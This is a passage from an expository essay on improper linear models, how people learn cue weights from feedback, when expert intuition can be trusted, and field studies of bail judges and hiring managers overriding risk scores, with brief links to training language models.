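Reinforcement learning fine-tuning often has a similar structure, because developers commonly penalise the model for moving far from its imitation-trained version. The habits it copied from people then serve as w_prior. The penalty helps if the copied weights are roughly right and there are few outcomes to learn from. But in Dawes and Corrigan's five tasks, the judges' weights did worse than equal weights, and in a case like that a strong penalty would keep the model close to a poor prior.

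### When equal weights fail

Wainer concluded that unequal weights are very rarely worth using if prediction is the only aim, provided that every cue points in the right direction and the cues are positively correlated.

If one of the three cues with a validity of 0.3 has the wrong sign, the validity of the sum drops from 0.44 to 0.19. With ten such cues, one wrong sign lowers the validity only from 0.57 to 0.53. Wainer advises leaving out any cue whose direction is uncertain.

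Negatively correlated cues are a more serious problem, because they are common when people choose among good options. In McClelland's example of travelling to work, the faster ways usually cost more. Even qualities that generally go together tend to conflict among the options worth considering. A committee doesn't need a formula to prefer an applicant with high test scores and high grades to one with low scores and low grades. Once it has set aside every applicant whom someone else beats on both measures, then of any two who remain, the one with higher scores must have lower grades. Dawes's two applicants are such a pair, which is why their order depended on the weights.

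McClelland measured the loss from wrong weights in these situations by the value of the option they select. Suppose the available options lie on a quarter-circle, so that gaining some of one quality means giving up some of the other, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights select an option worth 90 per cent of the best one, and reversed weights select one worth 60 per cent. The Automobile Club of Southern California had specified weights for 11 qualities of a car. Equal weights selected a car that scored 59 on the club's own scale, compared with 68 for its preferred car. A rough idea of importance was enough to find the preferred car, since weights based only on the rank order of the 11 qualities also selected it.

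The Denver bullets were also a choice of this kind, and McClelland's calculations show that the weights mattered even among the bullets that no other bullet beat on both safety and stopping power. On his scale, the safest bullet comes out best if the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, the one with the most stopping power comes out best if the weight is above 0.54, and a compromise comes out best in between. If the right weight were 0.7, the compromise bullet chosen by equal weights would be worth only 65 per cent as much as the best one. Hammond and Adelman's scheme in effect counted safety twice, which puts the weight on stopping power at a third, at the border between the safest bullet and the compromise.

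A language model that chooses among its own drafts may face the same problem. A draft that is both unclear and over budget will score poorly under almost any weights. The choice between a clear, cautious proposal and an ambitious, confusing one depends much more on the weights.

Any weighted sum can fail when cues interact. Suppose strict supervision improves the work of new staff and worsens that of experienced staff by the same amount. If the two groups are equally large, strictness has no correlation with performance, and a linear formula cannot use it to predict performance. Dawes requires that a higher value of each cue predict a better outcome whatever the values of the other cues. Many interactions meet this requirement. For instance, equal weights did almost perfectly on Yntema and Torgerson's ellipses because a higher value on any measurement always raised the total.

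Some variables have effects that reverse direction along their scale. Very low and very high body temperatures are both bad signs, so neither a positive nor a negative weight on temperature is right. Recording the distance from normal temperature solves this, but somebody has to know that it is needed.

Equal weights also do badly when a single cue carries nearly all the information, as in the last row of the table of invented cues, where they reduce the validity from 0.50 to 0.34. McClelland quotes a formula for the worst case from Einhorn and Hogarth's 1975 work. If all pairs of cues have the same correlation r̄, the equal-weight sum keeps at least √((1 + (k − 1)r̄)/k) of the best formula's validity, provided the best weights have the right signs. With a correlation of 0.2, this minimum is 0.68 for three cues and 0.53 for ten, because nine nearly useless cues then dilute the good one.

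A person who knows which cue dominates can use a different simple rule, such as "take-the-best", which chooses between two options on the most valid cue that separates them and ignores the rest. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compares several simple rules, including this one, and finds that the pattern of true weights determines which rule suits a task. Noise and overlap between cues narrow the differences between the rules, but the sensible ones still disagreed in 8 to 30 per cent of the cases examined.

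### Why mismatched weights still cost so much

The flat maximum seems to conflict with Karelaia and Hogarth's lens model averages, in which judges lose about a fifth of the available validity through mismatched weights. Much of the conflict comes from different ideas of what counts as a small loss. A judge can get a matching of 0.80 by exactly reversing the importance of two uncorrelated cues. That may seem high for such a bad mistake, but it still reduces validity by 20 per cent and explained variation by 36 per cent.

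A comment on the forum post *The robust beauty of improper linear models* considers a forecaster who knows the signs of the true weights but not their sizes. If the true weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and there are many uncorrelated cues, equal weights with the correct signs achieve √(2/π), or about 0.80, of the best validity. The judges' average matching was 0.81, so they would have done about as well as this forecaster if the cues had been uncorrelated and the true weights this uneven. If ten cues instead correlate 0.3 with one another, knowing only the signs is enough for a matching of about 0.95.

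A minority of tasks outside the flat region also lowered the judges' average. A judge who gets a cue's sign wrong or overlooks a dominant cue can lose most of the available validity. Chance in fitting the best weights accounts for some of the remaining loss.

Training on outcomes can therefore help most when a copied judgement weights an important cue in the wrong direction or leaves it out. If the copied weights have the right signs and the cues overlap, adjusting the weights adds little accuracy.

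### Flexible models and changing conditions

With enough data, a flexible machine learning model can find interactions and reversals that a weighted sum would miss, but in practice the gains in predicting social and medical outcomes have often been small. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 review of clinical prediction studies, which found that machine learning did not consistently do better than logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. It also cites the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik and colleagues, 2020), in which many teams built models to predict life outcomes and achieved only limited accuracy on several of them.

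Limited accuracy does not show that flexible models are no better than linear ones, since both may lack the facts that matter. But poor data do tend to reduce the advantage of flexibility, because noise weakens the complicated parts of a relationship more than the simple ones, though it doesn't remove them. Lin and colleagues give an example where a recorded cue is an imperfect measure of some true state, and the two are normally distributed with correlation r. When a forecaster has only the cue, the straight-line part of the relationship between the true state and the outcome is multiplied by r. The next part, a simple curve, is multiplied by r², and the one after that by r³. With r = 0.6, these factors are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22.

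A flexible model can also learn a real pattern that does not hold elsewhere. Suppose that patients above a certain age do 10 points worse than a straight line predicts at one hospital, but similar patients do only 4 points worse at a second. For these patients, a flexible model trained at the first hospital will be wrong by 6 points at the second, while a linear model that ignores the pattern will be wrong by 4. Lin and colleagues prove that the linear model has lower squared error whenever less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over. Their proof assumes that the linear part of the relationship and the mix of patients stay the same. If the flexible model also has larger estimation errors, more than half of the pattern must carry over before it does better.

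A linear model has no such protection if the straight-line relationship itself changes. If one hospital orders a blood test only for its sickest patients and another orders it for everyone, having had the test predicts a bad outcome only in the first hospital. A linear model can learn this misleading cue as easily as a flexible one can. Testing on randomly chosen patients from the first hospital would not reveal the mistake in either model, so Lin and colleagues recommend keeping whole hospitals, regions or periods out of the training data and testing on those.

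## Experiments on learning weights from experience

A regression can learn useful weights from a table of past cases and outcomes. Many experts have seen more cases than such a table contains, yet their weights seem no better than a beginner's. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, matching averaged 0.83 for novices, 0.84 for people with some training, and 0.68 for experts, whose tasks were less predictable.

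Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people learn weights, mostly with one kind of laboratory task. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on it. In a typical version, Todd and Hammond (1965) gave 72 students at the University of Colorado a series of cards. Each card showed a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. The size of the circle and the positions of the chord and pointer were the cues, and a number on the back of the card was the criterion. The student estimated the number, learned the right answer and went on to the next card. The drawings mean nothing outside the laboratory, so students can't rely on earlier knowledge. The experimenter knows the true weights and can estimate the student's by regression, as in the lens model studies.

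People do learn something from outcomes in such tasks. Holzworth summarises an experiment in which Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The learners reached a validity of about 0.73, compared with a best possible 0.83. Their weights averaged 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, in the right order but closer to equal than the best weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Their consistency was about 0.90, and the other figures imply a matching of about 0.94, so they lost slightly more accuracy through inconsistency than through wrong weights.

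The same researchers gave 29 nurses three cues with weights of two thirds, one third and zero. Within 20 trials, the nurses were weighting the cues in the right order. After 100 trials the experimenters reversed the weights, and the nurses needed more than 40 further trials to learn the new order.

In a harder task, Brehmer and Qvarnström gave 60 students fictitious medical diagnoses to make in 1973, and the students could not work out the best weights from experience. They could report quite accurately which weights they were using, but they had no way of telling that those weights were wrong.

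### Outcomes, one's own weights and the true relations

With outcome feedback, learners see the criterion's value on each trial. Researchers have also tried giving them cognitive feedback and task information. Cognitive feedback describes learners' own judgements, such as the weights they have been using. Task information describes how the cues actually relate to the criterion.

Todd and Hammond found that students who could compare their own use of the cues with the cues' true validities did better than students who saw only the right answers. Students who received both did no better than those who received only the comparison. In 1973 Hammond, Summers and Deane reported a stronger result from 30 students, some of whom saw the outcome after every trial, some of whom received information about the task, and some of whom received both. According to the abstract that Holzworth reprints, outcome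 feedback was unnecessary for improvement and impeded performance. The sample was small, so the harm is less certain than the lack of benefit.

Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in 138 learning tasks. The groups below overlap because some experiments gave more than one kind of feedback. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Feedback | Tasks | Validity, first block | Gain | Validity, last block |
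|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Learner's own judgements | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| True relations | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

They conclude that task information is the most effective kind of feedback. Learners who received it gained the most, but they also started lowest and still finished lowest. The regressions are better evidence because they control for the starting level and for features of the task. In these, task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the product of matching and consistency, which measures a judge's skill separately from the predictability of the task. It had no significant effect on validity. Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback had no detectable effect on either measure.

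The table probably understates how much people learn from outcomes, because some learning happens during the first block, as it did with the nurses. The gain without feedback is odd, since nobody can discover a cue's true weight without information about the criterion. Those learners may have become more consistent, or the ten tasks may have been unusual in some other way.

Providing task information also requires somebody to work out the true relations first, and anyone who has done so could use them as a formula instead. Teaching the relations to the expert makes most sense when the expert also knows things that the formula leaves out.

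Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, tested several types of feedback on 972 students at Indiana University. On each of 300 trials, students saw a square or a triangle built from horizontal or vertical bars and predicted whether a left or a right arrow would follow. In one version of the task, one cue was worthless and the other had a correlation of about 0.6 with the arrow; in the other version, the correlations were about 0.4 and 0.6. All the students saw the correct arrow after each prediction. Every 10 or 20 trials, most also saw a five-second message giving the cues' true weights, the weights the student had been using, both sets of weights, or the percentage of correct predictions.

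The abstract reports that every kind of message except the percentage made performance worse, but Castellan's analysis found no systematic difference in the proportion of correct predictions between the kinds of message. The safest reading is that the messages did not help.

This was also a weak test of whether people can use information about weights. With two yes-or-no cues, the best strategy is always to follow the stronger one, so a student needs to know only which cue that is and which arrow each of its values predicts. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Weston, Newell and colleagues, 2009) found that extra feedback can help in tasks of this kind if it lets people infer the direction of each cue. Castellan's instructions described the weights as running from zero for a useless cue to one for a perfect cue, so a student could learn from them how far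 to trust the shape, but not whether a square meant left or right.

### Why people learn little from outcomes

Chance has a large effect on single outcomes. Suppose that two uncorrelated cues have true weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Even a regression needs about 700 cases before the difference between the weights is twice its standard error. An admissions officer who sees the results of 30 students a year would need 23 years. Learning the difference would also barely improve predictions, because the correct weights have a validity of 0.36 and equal weights have a validity of 0.35. Larger mistakes should show up much sooner, since about 40 cases are enough to show that a cue with a weight of 0.3 has some predictive value. Chance can therefore explain why experts get the finer differences wrong, but not why experienced pathologists would weight an informative cue in the wrong direction.

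People may also respond too strongly to each outcome. Suppose the best weights for three uncorrelated, normally distributed cues give a validity of 0.50. After every case, a learner changes each weight by a tenth of the prediction error multiplied by the cue's standard score. The weights eventually become right on average, but each new error moves them again, and validity settles at about 0.40. Using a hundredth instead of a tenth would raise this to 0.49, but the learner would need about 230 cases to get nine tenths of the way from zero to the right weights. In a task where the best validity is 0.90, the faster learner still reaches 0.88, because there is much less random variation in the outcomes. A regression avoids overreacting by giving each case less influence as the number of cases grows.

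Hammond and Summers argued in 1972 that poor judgement often comes from applying knowledge inconsistently rather than from lacking it. An experiment by Connolly and Miklausich fits this view. They added three levels of error to the outcomes that people saw, and Holzworth reports that more error made judgements worse, mainly by making people less consistent.

People also seem to look for a rule without exceptions. If one event happens 80 per cent of the time, always predicting it will be right 80 per cent of the time, while predicting it on a random 80 per cent of trials will be right only 68 per cent of the time. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson and Ulehla, 21 people produced the events themselves by throwing a die, so they had little reason to expect a hidden pattern. They chose the more likely event more often than 21 others who saw a sequence prepared in advance. Telling people about chance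 may not be enough. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna found in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks* (1978) that it did not change people's strategies in tasks with a single cue. *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks* (1980) reports that giving the task a subject matter that people regard as uncertain did not change people's general approach either.

Extra cues can interfere with learning even when they don't help predict the outcome. In a later study with 595 students, Castellan found that irrelevant cues made predictions worse, and that this effect had shrunk but not disappeared after 400 trials. Brehmer had students learn two single-cue tasks at the same time, and the weaker cue interfered more with learning the stronger one than the other way round.

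Correlated cues should make weights harder to learn, because the cues seldom vary separately. If the two cues with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 correlated 0.8, a regression would need about 3,100 cases instead of 700 to tell the weights apart. But the evidence that this hinders people is mixed. Armelius and Armelius gave 42 students a task in which one cue was useful only because it corrected another. When the cues were correlated, the students could afterwards reproduce the cues' correlation and validities fairly well, so their difficulty was in turning this knowledge into weights. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, practice seems to have helped most where cues were highly correlated. The product of matching and consistency in those tasks was 0.46 without practice and 0.83 with it, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 where the cues were uncorrelated. The figures for highly correlated cues come from only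 13 and 12 tasks, and the practised and unpractised tasks were different.

### Outcomes that experts never see

People in laboratory experiments are told the right answer immediately after every judgement, whereas many experts learn it years later or never, and often only for the people they selected.

Suppose a school admits the top fifth of its applicants on the sum of a test score and a grade average. Among all applicants, the two are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with later success. Among the admitted students, anyone with a low test score must have high grades, so the two now correlate at about −0.64, and the correlation between test score and later success falls to about 0.09. A teacher of these students will reasonably conclude that the test hardly matters. A regression on both measures would still recover the right weights, because it compares students with the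 same grades, but few people can do such a regression in their heads.

Selection can also prevent people from correcting a bad policy. If 80 per cent of all applicants would succeed, a committee that admits people at random will see about 80 per cent of them succeed and may credit its own judgement. It never learns that those it rejected would have done just as well. Similarly, bank loan officers find out whether a company repays only if somebody lends to it.

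An expert's actions can even create the evidence that seems to confirm their predictions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) repeats the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. Hogarth calls such settings "wicked" environments, in which more practice makes a person more confident of something false.

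### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

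Nurses in neonatal intensive care appear to meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, though at first they could not explain how. When interviewed about particular cases, they described a set of cues. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict its future price.

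Without these conditions, even confident judgements can be inaccurate. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments barely predicted how candidates performed there, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate. The feedback was clear, but it covered the assessments as a whole and did not show which cue he had misread.

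Kahneman and Klein say that studies in Meehl's tradition have not found clinicians missing highly valid cues that a formula uses, and that people normally find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and fast feedback. But finding a cue does not guarantee good predictions. Most of Libby's loan officers predicted less accurately than one of the ratios they had asked for would have done alone.

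The lens model data only partly support the first condition. Across all tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that predictability correlated at −0.01 with matching and 0.08 with consistency. In field studies, the correlations were 0.22 with matching, which was not statistically significant, and 0.52 with consistency. Experts in regular environments therefore seem to apply their weights more steadily, but there is little sign that their weights are better.

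*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared whole occupations. As Kahneman and Klein summarise the lists, experts did well in livestock judging, astronomy, test flying, chess, accounting, and grain and soil inspection. They did poorly in stockbroking, clinical psychology, psychiatry, college admissions, court judgements, personnel selection and intelligence analysis. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. The successful experts mostly judged things that stay the same while being examined, whereas the unsuccessful ones mostly predicted what people would do. The successful experts' work also more often had predictable outcomes and good feedback.

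The two lists may exaggerate the contrast, because different researchers studied the two groups. Shanteau notes that decision researchers had concentrated on fields such as clinical psychology, and cognitive psychologists on fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein add that researchers who study successful experts usually compare them with their peers, whereas sceptics use the much harder test of comparing experts with the best available formula. A livestock judge could easily do well compared with other judges but still be less accurate than the formula.

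Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and agreed closely with each other. The forecasters did about as well as a linear regression and better than the forecasting model then in operation. Their validity for temperature was 0.96. They predict the next day's temperature every day and always learn the result, whatever they forecast. Forecasters are less successful with hail, which is harder to predict and gives them less practice because it is rare.

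People who predict violence or other reoffending have almost none of these advantages. The outcome may take years, some offences never come to light, and a prisoner whom a psychiatrist considers too dangerous to release cannot prove the psychiatrist wrong. In Burgess's parole study, which covered more than violence, one psychiatrist's predictions of failure were right 30 per cent of the time, barely above the overall violation rate, and the other's were right about half the time. A model trained to copy these psychiatrists would learn judgements that outcomes had barely corrected, without the years of daily correction that a model copying weather forecasters would benefit from.

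Comparing weather forecasters with parole psychiatrists cannot show how much of the difference between them is due to feedback, because temperature is also far easier to predict than human behaviour. Forecasters usually see computer forecasts before making their own, so part of their accuracy may come from a formula. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give prompt, complete reports of outcomes to one group of parole psychiatrists but not to another, then compare both groups with the same rule several years later.

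## Field records: rules in use and experts who override them

Goldberg's 29 psychologists rated patients who had already been diagnosed, so their ratings had no consequences. A judge who reads a risk score before setting bail decides whether somebody goes to jail, and often knows things about the case that the score leaves out. Court records include both the score's recommendation and the judge's decision, so researchers can find every case in which the judge overrode the rule and check whether doing so was a good idea.

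The obvious check is to see what happened afterwards but, as with parole and admissions, there are no outcomes for the people whom a judge jailed or a firm rejected. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determined which cases have an outcome, or label. It can bias a comparison in the rule's favour. Suppose a judge jails a man who arrives shouting threats. Released defendants with the same criminal record are probably safer than he is, so an estimate based on them understates the risk of releasing him. Training a language model on outcomes leaves the same gap when the model rates four drafts and submits one, because the funder's answer covers only that draft.

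Researchers can avoid the problem by studying bail courts, because many of them assign cases to whichever judge is on shift. Over thousands of cases, lenient and strict judges see a similar mix of defendants, so the lenient judges' results show what happens when defendants a strict judge would have jailed are released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared a flexible machine learning model with judges on bail decisions in New York City. They trained the model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. They then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, all of whom had known outcomes, and simulated jailing those the model ranked riskiest until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. With the same number of people in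 jail, the model's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices had.

A broader simulation suggested that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no increase in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The simulation is also less reliable than the comparison between judges because it relies on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

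### Bail judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who, unlike the New York judges, had a risk score to consult. They worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to introduce one. The records cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's rule gives points for facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges, and converts these into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone with the top score for the risk of a new arrest. Judges can override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases.

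| The rule's recommendation | Share of cases | Share whom judges released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 88% | about 14% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% | about 29% |

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. The last column follows from two figures in the study. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among all released defendants, and it was 14.8 percentage points higher in the second row than in the first.

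Judges released about half of the people the rule would have jailed, and those people had twice the misconduct rate of the other defendants they released. The judges could make up for this only by jailing low-risk defendants who would have misbehaved if released. The rule alone would have released everyone in the first row of the table and nobody in the second, which is about as many people as the judges released. By a rough calculation from the table, the judges would have matched the rule's results only if about 27 per cent of the low-risk defendants they jailed would otherwise have missed court or faced a new arrest.

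Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by plotting each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants released, and extending the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. For low-risk defendants, the line reached a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent. This implies a rate of about 10 per cent among those the judges jailed. Even the top of the margin of error, about 23 per cent, is below the 27 per cent the judges needed.

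The full analysis repeats this at many cutoffs and compares each judge with the rule at the judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges don't look unskilled merely for being lenient. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the rule, and misconduct was 2.4 points higher on average than under the rule. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, since judges might reasonably care more about violence than about missed hearings, 91 per cent did worse. A more sophisticated model using the same facts would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points.

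The study's most quoted result, that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, and it depends on an estimate that only 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Combined with the table, that estimate implies a rate of about 8 per cent for the high-risk defendants whom judges jailed, which would make them safer than the low-risk ones. The estimate is probably a little too low. If the jailed high-risk defendants were as risky as the released ones, the overall rate would be about 16 per cent, and the judges would have done about as well as random release. The comparison with the rule depends much less on this estimate.

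### The judges who improved on the rule

About a tenth of the judges did better than the rule. Meehl had wanted studies that followed the same clinicians over time, and these records make a similar study of judges possible. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated 0.64 after a correction for statistical noise. So some judges really are more skilled, but experience, sex, political party and legal training did not predict which ones. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but with about eight characteristics examined, one weak association could easily be chance.

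The better judges overrode the rule about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. To find how the two groups differed, the researchers fitted a model to each group's release decisions, using only the facts the rule used. This is judgemental bootstrapping with a flexible model in place of a weighted sum.

The weaker judges' decisions produced 3.5 points more misconduct than the rule, while a model of those decisions produced only 0.7 points more. The better judges' decisions produced 1.5 points less misconduct than the rule, but a model of them came within 0.2 points of the rule. Imitation removed most of the weaker judges' errors but also nearly all of the better judges' advantage. It can't recover what an expert noticed if the training data don't contain it.

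It isn't clear what the better judges noticed. Judges in this city usually decide from a written report, before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. The researchers coded extra facts from these reports, such as the defendant's address and any aggravating circumstances, but adding them hardly changed the model's results. The coding may have lost something in the text, or the better judges may have combined the facts in a way the model missed. A language model trained on the full reports might learn more than this one.

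The weaker judges were harsher towards defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much, and more lenient towards defendants with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also seem to have reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and didn't change among the better ones, though the difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance. Such reactions make a judge's strictness vary from day to day, which is the more harmful kind of inconsistency.

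### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover is the main worry in these jobs because the median worker stays 99 days and spends several weeks of that in paid training. The firms adopted an online test that rates applicants green, yellow or red, using the answers that had best predicted success among earlier workers. Because sites began using the test at different times, the researchers could compare sites with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about a quarter longer.

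Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers went against the test by counting every pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant and left the higher-rated one unhired. They divided this count by the largest number of such pairs that the pool allowed to get an exception rate. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The hired yellow forms a pair with each of the three unhired greens, which makes three pairs. Hiring three yellows would have made 15, so the exception rate is 20 per cent. The average rate was 22 per cent in data covering 445 managers and 91,000 hires after the test was introduced.

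Managers whose exception rates were one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average hired people whose stays were about 6 per cent shorter, even among managers at the same site with similar applicants. At sites with exception rates one standard deviation above average, the test lengthened stays by only about 9 per cent. Where the firms recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they do not seem to have been trading longer stays for faster work.

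These records also lack outcomes for applicants whom a firm never hired. But managers passed over some applicants and hired them in a later month, which allows a partial check. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red did, and yellows about 12 per cent longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellow, which is within the margin of error. Hiring a red ahead of better-rated applicants was usually a mistake, but choosing a yellow over a green may have made little difference.

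The records do not show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception. The main result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this mistake is less likely. The result may not extend to skilled work or teamwork. These managers did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

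### How often is there a broken leg?

Meehl's broken-leg example is the best argument for letting experts override a rule, but a broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost certain to keep Professor Glotz at home. A judge's impression that a defendant seems unreliable is hard to verify and only loosely related to what the defendant will do, and a judge can form such an impression in almost every case.

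Overriding a yes-or-no prediction helps only if the rule is wrong in that case, so an expert's overrides improve accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. If the rule is wrong in 20 per cent of all cases, the expert must pick cases in which it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as usual.

FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a company whose managers overrode 48 per cent of a model's recommendations about which products to stock. Overrides that they probably should not have made accounted for 38 per cent of all decisions, and overrides that were probably right accounted for about 10 per cent. In roughly another 10 per cent, they accepted a recommendation that they might have improved. So they corrected about half of the recommendations that needed it and overrode nearly half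 of those that didn't, about what they would have achieved by choosing at random. Their judgement was more valuable when it drew on information outside the historical data.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), overrides by managers at a car-parts retailer also reduced profits overall, though the effect varied over a product's life cycle. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others in which most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

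Some experts seem to use extra information well. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports that when parole officers moved people to stricter supervision than a risk score recommended, reoffending fell consistently. This is good evidence that the overrides helped, but weaker evidence that the officers predicted better than the score, because stricter supervision might have reduced reoffending by anyone near the threshold. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examined college advisers, who learn about students' struggles and interests in regular meetings. It identified five kinds of support that advisers may have targeted using information an algorithm would not have had. Parole officers and advisers spend time with the people they judge, whereas the bail judges mostly read a report.

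### Combining the expert with the rule

In *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (1993), Yaniv and Hogarth proposed that whether people or models predict better depends on how much contextual information exists and whether both have it. People and models have different strengths, so combining their predictions can be more accurate than choosing one.

Averaging a rule's predictions with an expert's can do better or worse than the rule alone, depending on how much the two overlap. Suppose the rule has a validity of 0.40 and the expert 0.30. If their predictions correlate 0.3, the average of the two, on a common scale, has a validity of 0.43. If they correlate 0.8, the average has a validity of 0.37, which is worse than the rule alone. With enough past cases, it is safer to enter the expert's rating into a regression as one more cue. This raises validity to 0.44 in the first example. In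 the second, the regression gives the rating almost no weight, and validity stays at about 0.40.

*The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* describes an experiment with 68 monthly time series. Combined forecasts were more accurate than single ones, and averaging the forecasts worked far better than having people combine them by judgement.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. The differences below are in standard deviations.

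| Person and AI together, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| the person alone | +0.64 |
| the better of the two | −0.23 |
| the AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| the person alone, where the person was better | +0.46 |

In one of these experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

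Comparing against the better of two noisy results sets the standard slightly too high, but that can hardly explain a loss of 0.54. AI systems have also improved greatly since 2023, so tasks where giving a person the final say reduces accuracy are probably more common now. The experiments provide little evidence about averaging with fixed weights, because very few of the systems can have used it.

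Angelova and colleagues could not test whether the score improved judges' bail decisions, because every judge saw it. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a randomised trial in Utah that allows comparisons between a judge alone, a judge with a score and the score alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports laboratory evidence that agrees with the pooled results. People who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still much less accurately than the algorithm.

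### What rules in use can cost

A rule can become less accurate as people, laws and policing change, and selective labels make this hard to notice. If a court jails everybody above a cutoff, it stops learning whether those people were dangerous. Judges who override the rule and release some of them reveal some of the missing outcomes, and comparisons of accuracy leave out this benefit of discretion. The mid-Atlantic city updated its rule several times to reflect its current defendants. The hiring test showed no early decline, and its benefit seems to have grown over the first couple of years, perhaps because managers were learning to use it.

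Recht worries that people who defer to software lose their own skill. Neither the bail study nor the hiring study tested this, but there is some evidence that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

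Errors can also fall unequally on different groups. When Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, only about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the rule would have produced. The judges who were more accurate than the rule also tended to be fairer. *Man and machine* describes a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but few high-quality studies.

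### Why people resist rules

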